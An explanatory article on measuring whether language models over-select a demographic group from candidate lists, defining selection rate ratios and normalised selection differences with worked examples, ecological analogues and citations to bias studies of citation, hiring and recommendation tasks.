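# Measuring whether a language model over-selects a demographic group from candidate lists: selection rate ratios and normalised selection differences

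## Selections, availability and exposures

People and programs often ask language models to pick from a list of candidates, such as research papers, job applicants or social media posts. Measuring whether a model picks one demographic group too often takes more than counting its picks, because the groups are seldom equally numerous in the list, and an experiment may show the model one group more often than another. The selection rate ratio and the normalised selection difference correct for these differences. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) introduced both scores under these names to measure whether models favour papers by men or by women when choosing references. Both are calculated from the same few counts.

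### One list of 20 papers

In He's task, the model receives the title and abstract of a manuscript and a list of papers that the manuscript might cite. Each entry has an identifier, the authors' names, a title and an abstract. The prompt instructs the model to return a fixed number of the most relevant papers, in order of relevance. In one set-up, the model must return 10 papers from a list of 20. Five of the 20 carry only names of one gender, and the other fifteen carry only names of the other gender. In the example used here, the five carry women's names, and a "women's paper" is any paper listed under women's names, whoever wrote it.

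The same kind of choice arises when a model shortlists résumés, as in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), or recommends posts. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) had three models recommend posts.

The picks alone do not show even which group a model favours. Suppose that the model returns eight men's papers and two women's papers (these figures are illustrative, not He's results). That is four to one, but the list was already three to one, so much of the imbalance was already in the list. If the list had held 16 men's papers and 4 women's, the same picks would have been exactly proportionate. With ten of each, they would show a strong lean towards men. With 17 and 3, they would show a lean towards women, because the model would have taken two of the three women's papers and fewer than half of the men's.

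The *candidate list*, or pool, is the set of items in one prompt that the model must choose from. The *quota* is the number of items it must pick from that list, and does not refer here to places reserved for a group. A group's *availability* is its share of the items in the list. An *exposure* is one appearance of one item, under one group label, in one candidate list. A group's *selection rate* is its selections divided by its exposures. *Parity* is the value a score takes when the model selects every group at the same rate.

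| Names on the paper | Exposures | Availability | Selections | Share of selections | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | 5 | 25% | 2 | 20% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Men's | 15 | 75% | 8 | 80% | 8/15 ≈ 53.3% |
| All | 20 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10/20 = 50% |

The model selected 40% of the women's papers and 53.3% of the men's. Equal treatment would put both rates at 50%, the quota divided by the length of the list. That would require selecting two and a half women's papers, which is impossible. The nearest whole numbers, two and three, are equally far from parity. This answer alone therefore gives no grounds for calling the model biased, so researchers collect answers to many lists before they compare groups.

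The quota also links the two rates. With ten places, a model that picks one more women's paper must drop a men's paper. The women's rate then rises by 20 percentage points, to 60%, while the men's rate falls by less than 7, because one paper is a fifth of the women's papers but only a fifteenth of the men's. Without a quota, a model can pick one more candidate without dropping another. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, for each job, a model scores 41 versions of a résumé from 1 to 100, and every version with the highest score counts as shortlisted. An even-handed model could give all 41 the same score, so the ideal rate for every group is 100%.

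US employment rules have long used the term "selection rate" in this sense. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), published in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, define it as the proportion of candidates "who are hired, promoted, or otherwise selected". Federal agencies generally treat a group's rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower rate that works to the group's disadvantage. In the example, the women's rate is 0.75 of the men's, which is below four-fifths. If the model had picked three women's papers and seven men's, the men's rate would have been 0.78 of the women's, which is also too low. Every possible answer to this list fails the four-fifths test in one direction or the other. The guidelines allow for this, since a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers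 and lacks statistical significance. They may not stand much longer. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review. The arithmetic does not depend on the guidelines, and researchers who study language models also use the term "selection rate". *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes earlier findings that some models have biased selection rates for different demographic groups.

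Availability refers only to the candidate list, which is usually the product of an earlier choice. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) describes a Danish recruitment agency where a text-matching system searches more than 160,000 CVs and suggests candidates to recruiters before they begin their own search. If such a system had already passed over most of the older applicants, a language model choosing from its suggestions could select from every age group at the same rate and still produce a shortlist with hardly anyone over 60. Similarly, a score computed on the list of 20 references can't be used to explain why only five of the papers on it were by women.

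### When exposures outnumber items

With a single list, the number of exposures equals the number of items. With several lists, exposures outnumber distinct items if any item appears in more than one list. For each combination of model, platform and prompt in *Polarization by Default*, Pagan and colleagues drew 100 lists of 100 posts from a stock of 5,000, and the same post could appear in more than one list. This gives 10,000 exposures, an average of two per post in the stock, with some posts appearing more often and some not at all.

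Exposures and selections are easy to confuse. The paper gives its scale as 540,000 recommendations, but that figure matches the number of exposures in the design it describes, which has 100 lists of 100 posts in each of 54 conditions. The models picked 10 posts from each list, so they made 54,000 selections.

A later experiment by an overlapping team used each post only once per condition. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, sorted 10,000 posts by date and split them into 100 lists of 100. They used the same lists in all 90 conditions, so each post had 90 exposures over the whole study. The posts came from 1,000 authors, so counting people would give a different total from counting posts or exposures.

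An item also gains exposures when an experimenter shows it under different names. In the test with references, each paper appears across four lists of 20, once under names of the smaller group and three times under names of the larger. Each paper therefore has four exposures, and group is a property of the exposure rather than of the paper.

The choice of denominator now matters. Four lists of 20 make 80 exposures, 20 under women's names and 60 under men's, and a quota of 10 per list makes 40 selections. If the model picks at the rates in the table, it selects women's papers 8 times and men's papers 32 times. The same 20 papers appear under both women's and men's names, so dividing by the number of papers would give selection rates of 40% for women and an impossible 160% for men. Dividing by exposures gives 8/20 and 32/60, or 40% and 53.3%, the same rates as in the single list.

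### Mirroring the list and responding to the label

"Does the model over-select men?" can mean two things. One is whether each group's share of the selections matches its share of the list, so that a group with a quarter of the candidates gets about a quarter of the places. The other is whether the model would choose differently if only the candidates' group labels changed.

Anyone who has the lists and the answers can check for mirroring by counting, but the size of the measured gap depends on the baseline. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan and colleagues subtract a group's share of the whole list from its share of the recommended posts. In the later experiment, they subtract its share of the posts that the model did not pick. For the 20 papers, women's share of the selections is 20%, their share of the list is 25%, and their share of the ten rejected papers is 30%. The same answer yields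 a shortfall of 5 percentage points by the first method and 10 by the second. The difference from the list always equals the difference from the rejected items multiplied by the fraction of the list that the model did not pick. Here that fraction is a half. When a model picks 10 posts from 100, the fraction is nine-tenths, so the choice of baseline hardly matters.

Researchers have to change the label to learn whether the model responds to it. The usual method comes from field experiments on hiring, in which researchers send employers matched applications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies this method to language models, using 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real job postings. The candidates in each pair have the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differ only in whether their names are typical of Black or White Americans.

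A model's selections can differ in demographic makeup from the candidate list even if the model does not respond to demographic labels. In the later experiment by Pagan and colleagues, the people who wrote the posts had answered a survey about themselves, and the researchers controlled how much of this information the models saw. When the models saw only the text of the posts, they still over-represented writers aged 65 and over among the recommended posts, by 3.5 percentage points on average. The models strongly favoured posts on news and social issues, which made up 48.7% of what the oldest group wrote and 15.3% of what those aged 18 to 24 wrote. Once the models had the text and figures such as likes and follower counts, adding the writers' age, gender, race and other attributes changed the recommendations comparatively little. Most of the demographic differences shrank but did not disappear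 when the researchers controlled for the features of the posts they could measure, so content does not fully explain them.

The reverse can also happen, and it is harder to notice. Suppose the five women's papers in the list of 20 are unusually relevant, and a model that could not see names would pick four of them. A model that marks down women's names might pick only two or three. Its selection would then match the make-up of the list as closely as possible, so a check for mirroring would not detect the bias.

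In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both mirroring and the effect of the label on the same four models, which rank résumés by how similar their text is to a job posting. To measure mirroring, they pooled versions of each résumé under the names of four groups (Black and White women, Black and White men) and tested whether the groups had equal numbers among the top 5% or 10%. To measure the effect of the label, they took the résumés that ranked highest for a posting, gave each a name from another group, and counted how many dropped out of the top set. On average, 45.75% of the top five dropped out.

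That figure is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because it doesn't record the direction of the changes. It would be just as high for a model that reshuffled its choices at random whenever a name changed. Seshadri and colleagues also tried edits with no demographic meaning, such as using a different name from the same group, adding a few typing errors or removing line breaks, and found that these sometimes changed the ranking about as much as changing the group did. Changes in a model's choices are evidence that it responds to the group only to the extent that they are larger, or more consistently in one direction, than the changes irrelevant edits produce.

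The comparison also requires that only the label changes. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked for salary estimates. The work history, education and skills were identical, but the names, titles and pronouns differed, as did some descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. In a smaller test on 300 résumés, the researchers separated the effect of the wording from that of the names, titles and pronouns. The names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect in only some cases, where they explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. A reader who saw only the first comparison could easily have attributed the whole gap to the candidate's apparent gender.

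Both questions use the same arithmetic, so the meaning of a pair of selection rates depends on how the lists were made. If the 20 papers carry their real authors' names, the rates of 40% and 53.3% may differ only because the men's papers suited the manuscript better. If an experimenter assigned the names, and each paper appeared under both a man's and a woman's name in comparable conditions, relevance can't explain the difference.

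### The term "selection bias"

He calls the main outcome of the study "selection bias", meaning the gap between each group's share of the chosen references and its share of the available ones. Statisticians also use the phrase for a sample that misrepresents a population because of how its members came to be in it, as when a midday telephone poll reaches mostly people who are at home. In the reference task, the bias is a preference in the model's choices. The analyst has the complete list of 20 papers, including the rejected ones, and studies how the model picked 10 of them, rather than using those 10 to learn about all 20.

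In research on how language models answer multiple-choice tests, the phrase also means a tendency to favour an answer because of its letter or position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn and found that some models avoided option D. This tendency is unrelated to demographic groups, but it can be mistaken for a group preference if one group's papers tend to appear higher in the list.

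## The selection rate ratio

The selection rate ratio (SRR) is a group's share of the selected items divided by its share of the available items. In the list of 20 papers, women's papers make up 20% of the selections and 25% of the list, so their ratio is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80. The men's ratio is 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07. A ratio of 1 indicates parity, above 1 over-selection, and below 1 under-selection.

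The women's papers received two places instead of the two and a half that a proportional split would have given them, or four-fifths of their proportional share. The similarity to the four-fifths rule is a coincidence, because that rule compares one group's selection rate with another's.

### From shares to rates

He's formula for the ratio is P(selected | g) / P(available | g), where g is a gender. The notation is misleading. P(selected | g) normally means the probability that the model selects a paper, given that the paper belongs to group g. This is the selection rate, which is 40% for women's papers. But He defines the term as the proportion of selected references that have gender g, which is 20% for women and would usually be written P(g | selected).

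The denominator has the same problem. Every paper on the list is available, so P(available | g), read literally, is always 1. Following the symbols would give ratios of 0.40 for women and 0.53 for men. Parity would be 0.50 for this quota but would change with the quota, so the definition in words is the one to use.

Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

P(g | selected) = P(selected | g) × P(g) / P(selected)

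Here P(g) is the group's availability and P(selected) is the selection rate for the whole list. Dividing both sides by P(g) gives two forms of the same score:

SRR = P(g | selected) / P(g) = P(selected | g) / P(selected)

The ratio therefore also equals the group's selection rate divided by the overall selection rate. For women's papers this is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, and for men's it is 0.533/0.50 = 1.07, as before. The two calculations agree for any set of counts, because (2/10)/(5/20) and (2/5)/(10/20) both equal (2 × 20)/(10 × 5).

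With several lists, the same calculation works on pooled exposures and selections. He instead calculates a separate ratio for each reference, and the average of these ratios may differ from the ratio of the pooled counts.

### The ratios average to 1

Multiplying a group's ratio by its availability gives back its share of the selections. These shares must add up to 1, so the ratios, weighted by availability, always average to 1:

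0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 1.067 = 0.20 + 0.80 = 1

A model therefore can't over-select every group. With only two groups, each ratio determines the other, so a chart that plots both for the same lists shows the same result twice. If the model had picked one women's paper instead of two, the women's ratio would have been 0.40 and the men's 1.20.

The smaller group's ratio always lies further from 1. The women's ratio is 0.20 below parity and the men's is 0.067 above it, a third as far, because there are three times as many men's papers. A ratio near 1 for the larger group is therefore weak evidence of even treatment. He reports that when women's papers were in the majority, their ratio was generally around 1, and concludes that the models selected them appropriately. But if a model picks seven of 15 women's papers and three of five men's, the women's ratio is 0.93 even though the model has taken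 47% of the women's papers and 60% of the men's. The men's ratio is 1.20.

The identity holds only for ratios from the same lists. He also compares the women's ratio in lists where women are the minority with the men's ratio in lists where men are the minority. These two ratios can vary independently. For example, a model that favours whichever group is larger would have both ratios below 1. In these comparisons, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a significantly higher ratio for men than for women in every condition. For the other three models, the ratios were around 1 and most of the differences were not significant.

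### The forage ratio

By the 1930s, ecologists were using this formula, called the "forage ratio", to study what animals eat. The animal's diet takes the place of the selected items, and the food available to it takes the place of the list. Charles Krebs, in *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences* (2021), traces the ratio to work by Savage in 1931 and by Williams and Marshall in 1938. In one of his examples, from a study of meadow voles in bluegrass fields, the grass *Bromus inermis* made up 3.6% of the voles' diet but 0.3% of the vegetation, so its forage ratio was 3.6/0.3 = 12.

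Ecologists often have to estimate availability from samples, and these estimates can be badly wrong for rare foods. In *An Analysis of Forage Preference Indices* (1982), Loehle and Rittenhouse got infinite ratios when a plant appeared in the diets of grazing animals but not in the sample of the pasture. This can't happen with a candidate list, because the analyst knows exactly what was on it.

Jacobs (1974) proved the equivalence between shares and rates in *Quantitative Measurement of Food Selection*, showing that the forage ratio equals the rate at which an animal depletes one food divided by the rate at which it depletes all the food together. Jacobs thought this made the ratio useless for comparing foods of unequal abundance. The overall rate is an average over all the foods, so both it and the forage ratio change when the mix of foods changes, even if the animal treats each food as before.

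The same is true of papers. Suppose a model always selects women's papers at three-quarters of the rate for men's. The women's SRR is 0.80 when their papers make up a quarter of the list, 0.86 when they make up half and 0.92 when they make up three-quarters. The SRR rises because a larger group contributes more to the average it is compared with.

### The difference in shares

He's bias score subtracts the two shares instead of dividing them, which gives −5 percentage points for women's papers and +5 for men's. These differences always add up to zero. Multiplying a difference by the quota converts it to places, so with a quota of ten, five percentage points is half a place.

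The difference equals the group's availability multiplied by (SRR − 1), so a rare group can have a large ratio but a small difference. The voles ate twelve times as much *Bromus* as its abundance would suggest, but the difference was only 3.3 percentage points of their diet.

The two scores can even move in opposite directions. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, simulated employers who each hire through a panel of three interviewers. Every interviewer adds the same fixed bonus when judging applicants from one group, although group membership is unrelated to quality. The panels average their three judgments and hire the applicants who score above a common threshold, about 10% of the total. Arbuzov varied only the favoured group's share of the applicants. In the table, the ratios are Arbuzov's, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

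| Favoured group's share of applicants | SRR | Difference in shares | Favoured group's hiring rate / other group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.44 | +22.0 points | 2.6 |
| 35% | 1.62 | +21.7 points | 2.4 |
| 20% | 1.85 | +17.0 points | 2.3 |

With the bonus held constant, the SRR rises and the difference falls as the favoured group shrinks. Someone who looked only at the SRR would conclude that the interviewers were becoming more biased, and someone who looked only at the difference would conclude that they were becoming less biased. Each favoured applicant gains more from the bonus when fewer rivals also have it, but the bonus redirects fewer jobs in total. The SRR is more useful for judging how the bonus affects each member's chances, and the difference is more useful for judging how many places go to different applicants.

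### One group's rate divided by the other's

The rate ratio, in the last column of the table, varies least. It is one group's selection rate divided by the other's, which for the 20 papers is 0.40/0.533 = 0.75. Dividing the two SRRs gives the same result, 0.80/1.067 = 0.75, because the overall rate cancels out. Jacobs proposed this ratio as a replacement for the forage ratio and showed how to calculate it from shares alone. If r is the group's share of the selections and p is its share of the list, the rate ratio is r(1 − p) / [p(1 − r)]. For women's papers, this gives (0.20 × 0.75)/(0.25 × 0.80) = 0.75.

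The distinction affects how to read He's results. In the lists where each gender was the minority, the gap between the women's and men's ratios for GPT-4o was slightly wider when the minority was small. He notes that the pattern reversed in the lists where each gender was the majority, with a slightly wider gap when the minority was large.

A model with a constant preference would produce both patterns. In the earlier example of a model that always selects women's papers at three-quarters of the men's rate, increasing the minority from 5 papers in 20 to 8 narrows the gap between the two minority ratios from 0.43 to 0.34 and widens the gap between the two majority ratios from 0.14 to 0.23. The two patterns alone are therefore not evidence that GPT-4o's preference changed with the size of the minority. A constant preference probably isn't the whole explanation, though, since He found no significant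 difference between the genders in evenly split lists, where such a preference should still show up.

Papers name these scores inconsistently, so the only safe course is to check what is in the denominator. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, uses "selection rate ratio" for the worst-off group's rate divided by the best-off group's. In the example, that gives 0.75, whereas He's ratio is 0.80. *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* (2025) uses "representation ratio" for one group's selection rate divided by another's, although the name sounds like a comparison of shares.

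US juvenile justice policy has used both comparisons. In 1988 Congress told states to act if a minority group's share of the young people in custody exceeded its share of the general population. This is the same comparison as the SRR, with the general population in place of the candidate list. By 2009 the Justice Department's *DMC Technical Assistance Manual* was recommending a Relative Rate Index, which divides the rate for minority youth by the rate for white youth at each stage of the system. The denominator of each rate is usually the number of cases at the previous stage. For example, the probation rate is the number of probation placements per finding of delinquency. Shaw, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2008) argued for a similar "Disparity Index" in foster care.

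A rate ratio needs a reference group, and the Justice Department's index always uses white youth. The SRR instead compares every group with the whole list, so nobody has to choose a reference group.

### More than two groups

The SRR needs no change when there are more groups. Krebs gives figures for moose in a burnt area of Minnesota, where researchers counted 117 sets of tracks across four habitats.

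| Habitat | Share of area | Share of tracks | Ratio | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior of the burn | 34.0% | 21.4% | 0.63 | −12.6 points |
| Edge of the burn | 10.1% | 18.8% | 1.86 | +8.7 points |
| Forest edge | 10.4% | 25.6% | 2.47 | +15.2 points |
| Forest | 45.5% | 34.2% | 0.75 | −11.3 points |

The four ratios still average to 1 when weighted by area, but one ratio now determines only the weighted average of the other three, not each ratio individually.

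Loehle and Rittenhouse object to merging groups as a standard way to get back to two, because merging is only sound if the animal likes the merged foods equally. The ratio for a merged group is the weighted average of its members' ratios, so opposite preferences can cancel out. If the edge of the burn and the forest were counted as one habitat, its ratio would be 0.95, which would hide the moose's preference for the edge of the burn. Similarly, a model can select a broad category such as "ethnic minority applicants" at parity while under-selecting one of the groups inside it.

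Leaving a group out can distort the ratios more. Krebs reproduces a hypothetical example from Johnson (1980) in which an animal has three foods. The most common food makes up 60% of the supply but only 2% of the diet. A second food makes up 30% of the supply and 43% of the diet, a ratio of 1.43. If an ecologist excludes the most common food as unavailable, the second food makes up 75% of the remaining supply and 44% of the remaining diet. Its ratio falls to 0.59, so it now appears avoided rather than preferred, even though the animal has eaten the same meals.

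An analyst of candidate lists must make the same choice about papers whose authors' names have no clear gender. Dropping those papers can move a group from one side of parity to the other. But in Johnson's example, the rate ratio between the two remaining foods is about 0.26 with or without the third food, because the ratio is calculated from only those two.

### A lopsided scale

Under-selection gives a ratio between 0 and 1, while over-selection can give any ratio above 1. Krebs calls the range from zero to infinity "a nuisance". A group with twice its proportional share scores 2, which is 1 above parity, but a group with half its share scores 0.5, which is only 0.5 below.

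Averaging these ratios can therefore be misleading. If a model gives women's papers twice their share in one field and half their share in another, the mean ratio is 1.25, and the model seems to favour women overall.

Krebs reports one remedy, which is to divide each ratio by the sum of all the ratios, so that the results add up to 1. With four habitats, 0.25 then means no preference. This keeps the values between 0 and 1 but changes the benchmark, because it compares each habitat's ratio with the simple average of the four ratios, which is 1.43 for the moose. A habitat with a ratio between 1 and 1.43 would count as relatively avoided even though the moose used it more than expected from its area.

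Taking the logarithm of the ratios makes equal and opposite ones cancel when they are averaged. The natural logarithm of 1 is 0, that of 2 is 0.69 and that of 0.5 is −0.69, so the two fields in the example average to zero, which is parity. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, used the logarithm for this reason when they measured bias in LinkedIn's candidate search. They defined "skew" as the logarithm of a group's share of the top results divided by its desired share. If the desired share is the group's share of the qualified candidates, skew is the logarithm of the SRR. The desired share can also be a legal or voluntary target. Kaya and Bogers suggest skew for the ranked lists that recruiters get from CV search engines.

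In Geyik and colleagues' example, 32,000 men and 48,000 women qualify for a job, and the top 100 results contain 20 men and 80 women. The men's ratio is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5, so their skew is −0.69. (The paper gives −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm, although its formula specifies the natural logarithm.) The women's ratio is 1.33 and their skew is 0.29. The logarithm makes doubling and halving symmetrical, but the two groups' skews still differ in size. Only the logarithm of the rate ratio gives the groups equal and opposite scores, −0.98 for men relative to women and +0.98 for women relative to men.

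For a search with many groups, Geyik and colleagues report the lowest and highest skew, which belong to the most under-represented and most over-represented groups. If the desired shares add up to 1, the ratios average to 1, so the lowest skew is never above zero and the highest is never below it.

A ratio of zero has no logarithm, so the score is undefined when a model selects nobody from a group. Loehle and Rittenhouse describe a workaround that adds 0.1 to both percentages before dividing. If the model had picked none of the five women's papers, this would turn 0/25 into 0.1/25.1, whose logarithm is −5.5. Adding 1 instead would give −3.3, so the score depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. Pooling the answers to many lists before taking the logarithm usually removes the zero.

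## The normalised selection difference

The normalised selection difference (NSD) is the gap between two groups' selection rates divided by the sum of those rates. With the men's rate written as M and the women's as F, He's formula is:

NSD = (M − F)/(M + F)

M is the selection rate for papers under men's names, S_m/E_m, where S_m is the number of selections and E_m is the number of exposures. F is the same rate for women's names, S_f/E_f. The normalised selection difference is (M − F)/(M + F), which is 0 when the two rates are equal. In the list of 20 papers, M is 8/15 and F is 2/5, so the score is (0.533 − 0.400)/(0.533 + 0.400) = 0.143.

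He calculates one NSD for a whole set of lists, adding up the selections and exposures before applying the formula. Averaging the scores of separate lists can give a different answer. Suppose two lists each contain 15 men's papers and 5 women's papers, and a model selects eight men's and two women's papers from the first list and seven men's and three women's from the second. It has then selected 15 of 30 men's papers and 5 of 10 women's papers, so both rates are 50% and the NSD is 0. The lists' separate scores are 0.143 and −0.125, which average to 0.009, indicating a slight lean towards men even though the overall rates are equal.

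### The rate ratio on another scale

Let R be the men's rate divided by the women's, which is 1.333 in the example. (The rate ratio of 0.75 in the previous section is the same comparison the other way up.) Dividing the top and bottom of He's formula by the women's rate gives:

NSD = (R − 1)/(R + 1)

The score depends only on the ratio of the two rates, R. Solving for R gives R = (1 + NSD)/(1 − NSD), which converts a score back into a rate ratio.

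| NSD | Men's rate / women's rate | Women's rate as a share of men's | Men's rate if women's is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 98% | 20.4% |
| 0.02 | 1.04 | 96% | 20.8% |
| 0.042 | 1.09 | 92% | 21.8% |
| 0.111 | 1.25 | 80% | 25.0% |
| 0.143 | 1.33 | 75% | 26.7% |
| 0.333 | 2 | 50% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33% | 60.0% |

He's figure for GPT-4o across all fields when each gender is in the minority is 0.042, which means that the men's rate was about 9% higher than the women's. Readers can easily mistake this score for a 4% difference. For small scores, doubling the NSD gives roughly the percentage by which one rate exceeds the other. He's results table colours every score beyond 0.01 in either direction, which is where one rate is about 2% higher than the other. The colour marks the size of the score, not its statistical significance. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an NSD of 0.111.

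The NSD is also the hyperbolic tangent of half the natural logarithm of R. The hyperbolic tangent of x is (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1), and setting x to ½ ln R turns e^(2x) into R. Because the hyperbolic tangent of x is close to x when x is near zero, the NSD is about half of ln R near parity. Armas, Ordiales and Pugnaire (2004), in *Measuring Plant Interactions*, derived the same approximation for an identical index, which compares a plant's mass when it grows among neighbours with its mass when it grows alone. They found the approximation close when the larger quantity is less than twice the smaller. At R = 2, twice the NSD is 0.667 and ln R is 0.693. Further from parity the two diverge. The NSD flattens as it approaches −1 or +1, so very different ratios get similar scores, such as 0.90 for R = 19 and 0.95 for R = 39.

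Because of this flattening, NSDs from successive comparisons cannot be added together. Suppose a model selects 40% of applicants under 40, 20% of those aged 40 to 60 and 10% of those over 60. The NSD between neighbouring age groups is 0.333 both times, but between the youngest and the oldest it is 0.6, not 0.667. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, discuss the same problem with prices. If one item costs 200 marks and another 250, the second is 25% more expensive but the first is only 20% cheaper. Dividing the difference by the mean of the two prices removes this asymmetry and gives 22.2% in both directions. This measure is exactly twice the NSD, and it is not additive either. The paper shows that only the logarithm of the ratio, or a multiple of it, is additive. In the age example, the logarithm is 0.693 for each neighbouring pair and 1.386,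 their sum, for the youngest and oldest groups. An analyst who wants to combine successive comparisons should therefore use ln R and convert the result to an NSD at the end, if one is needed.

### The rates behind the score

Selection rates of 2% and 1% give an NSD of 0.333, and so do rates of 80% and 40%. With 1,000 exposures in each group, the favoured group gets 10 more selections than the other in the first case and 400 more in the second. Readers can't work out this difference from the NSD alone, so researchers need to report both selection rates with it.

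A plain gap in percentage points doesn't show how large the difference is relative to the selection rates. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo's rate of yes answers was 1.92 percentage points higher for male candidates than for female ones. The NSD is this gap divided by the sum of the two rates, so the gap and the NSD are equal only when the rates add up to 100%. If the two rates averaged 10%, the NSD would be 0.096 and the men's rate would be 21% higher than the women's. If they averaged 90%, the NSD would be 0.011 and the men's rate would be only 2% higher.

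The score also changes in size if the analyst counts rejections instead of selections. A model that selects 80% of one group and 40% of another rejects 20% and 60%. The NSD is about 0.33 for the selection rates and −0.5 for the rejection rates, although the gap is 40 percentage points either way. Scores from tasks where the model shortlists candidates are therefore not comparable with scores from tasks where it screens them out, even if the same people end up on the shortlist.

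Armas and colleagues compare their index, which divides the difference by the sum, with one that divides it by the larger quantity. For the 20 papers, the alternative gives 0.25, meaning that the women's rate is 25% below the men's. When one rate is half the other, it gives 0.5 rather than 0.333. Armas and colleagues concede that the alternative is more intuitive, but they prefer to divide by the sum, partly because the alternative needs a different formula depending on which quantity is larger.

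### Sign, end points and the undefined case

A positive NSD means that the men's rate is higher, because He puts men first in the formula. Putting women first would reverse the sign but not change the size. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also subtracts the women's rate from the men's, but in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tests models on hiring in Japan, positive values mean a preference for women. Both studies found that most of their models favoured women, so most of the gender gaps are negative in the first study and positive in the second.

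The sign of the NSD depends on the groups' selection rates, not on how many places each group gets. In the earlier example, the model picks seven of 15 women's papers and three of five men's. Women get most of the places, but the NSD is +0.125 because the model picks men's papers at a higher rate.

He describes −1 as complete female bias and +1 as complete male bias. The score reaches +1 whenever the model selects at least one men's paper and no women's papers, even if it selects only one man's paper in 1,000 exposures. An extreme score may therefore mean very little when counts are small. In many designs the score can't reach −1 or +1, because the quota is larger than either group and the model has to pick from both.

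The normalised selection difference can be calculated when only one group has a selection rate of zero, which is an advantage over the logarithm of the rate ratio. Armas and colleagues cite a review of 77 competition experiments, nine of which had a zero where the log ratio needed a positive number. Leaving such cases out would remove the strongest effects from the data.

The NSD is undefined if the model selects nothing from either group, because the formula becomes 0/0, or if either group has no exposures, because that group then has no selection rate. The first case can't happen with two groups and a quota, as long as the analyst counts the whole list. It can happen when someone calculates a score for a single paper that the model never picked under either set of names, or for two groups in a list where a third group took every place. Software that replaces an undefined score with zero,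 the value for parity, will make the model look more even-handed than the data justify.

### Ivlev's index

The NSD looks almost the same as *Ivlev's electivity index*, a well-known index in ecology named after V. S. Ivlev, who studied how fish feed. Ivlev's index is E = (r − p)/(r + p). In *Life in Extreme Conditions*, a study of fish in a thermal spring, r is a food's percentage of the diet and p is its percentage of the food in the environment. Applied to candidate lists, Ivlev's index compares a group's share of the selections with its share of the list, while the NSD compares two groups' selection rates.

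Dividing the top and bottom by p turns Ivlev's index into (SRR − 1)/(SRR + 1), the same transformation as before but applied to the selection rate ratio instead of the rate ratio. In the list of 20, it gives 0.032 for men's papers and −0.111 for women's, neither of which equals the NSD of 0.143. Like the SRR, it also depends on the make-up of the list. The table assumes a model that always selects women's papers at three-quarters of the rate for men's.

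| Women's share of the list | Ivlev's index, women | Ivlev's index, men | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.111 | 0.032 | 0.143 |
| 50% | −0.077 | 0.067 | 0.143 |
| 75% | −0.040 | 0.103 | 0.143 |

Ivlev's index also has a low maximum for groups that make up much of the list. If men's papers make up 75% of the list and the model selects only those, the index for men is (1 − 0.75)/(1 + 0.75), or 0.143, while the NSD is 1.

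Jacobs objected to Ivlev's index for the same reason as to the forage ratio, and modified both. The modified index is D = (r − p)/(r + p − 2rp), where r is a group's share of the selections and p is its share of the list. If men make up 0.80 of the selections and 0.75 of the list, D is 0.05/0.35, or 0.143, which is the NSD. D equals the NSD for any two groups in the same lists, because writing R in terms of shares turns (R − 1)/(R + 1) into D. The NSD is therefore in substance Jacobs's index from 1974. Jacobs's form is useful when a paper reports each group's share of the list and of the selections but not the counts. It does not work for comparisons such as He's between men in the minority and women in the minority, because the two rates come from different lists.

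Software documentation for these indices can contain errors, so it helps to check it against the formulas. For example, *Algorithms for Electivity Indices* (Quintans, 2019), the manual for an R package, gives the range of Jacobs's D as 0.1 to infinity, with 1 for random feeding. The actual range is −1 to +1, with 0 for random feeding.

### Manly's alpha

The NSD also equals the difference between the two groups' standardised selection ratios. A group's standardised ratio is its SRR divided by the sum of the two SRRs. Ecologists call this ratio *Manly's alpha*, in the version for a constant food supply. It is 1.067/(1.067 + 0.80) = 0.571 for men's papers and 0.429 for women's, a difference of 0.143.

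Each SRR is a group's selection rate divided by the overall rate, so the overall rate cancels when one SRR is divided by the sum of both. Men's alpha is therefore the men's rate divided by the sum of the two rates, and women's alpha is the women's rate divided by the same sum. Subtracting women's alpha from men's gives He's formula. Since the two alphas add up to 1, the NSD is also twice the men's alpha minus 1.

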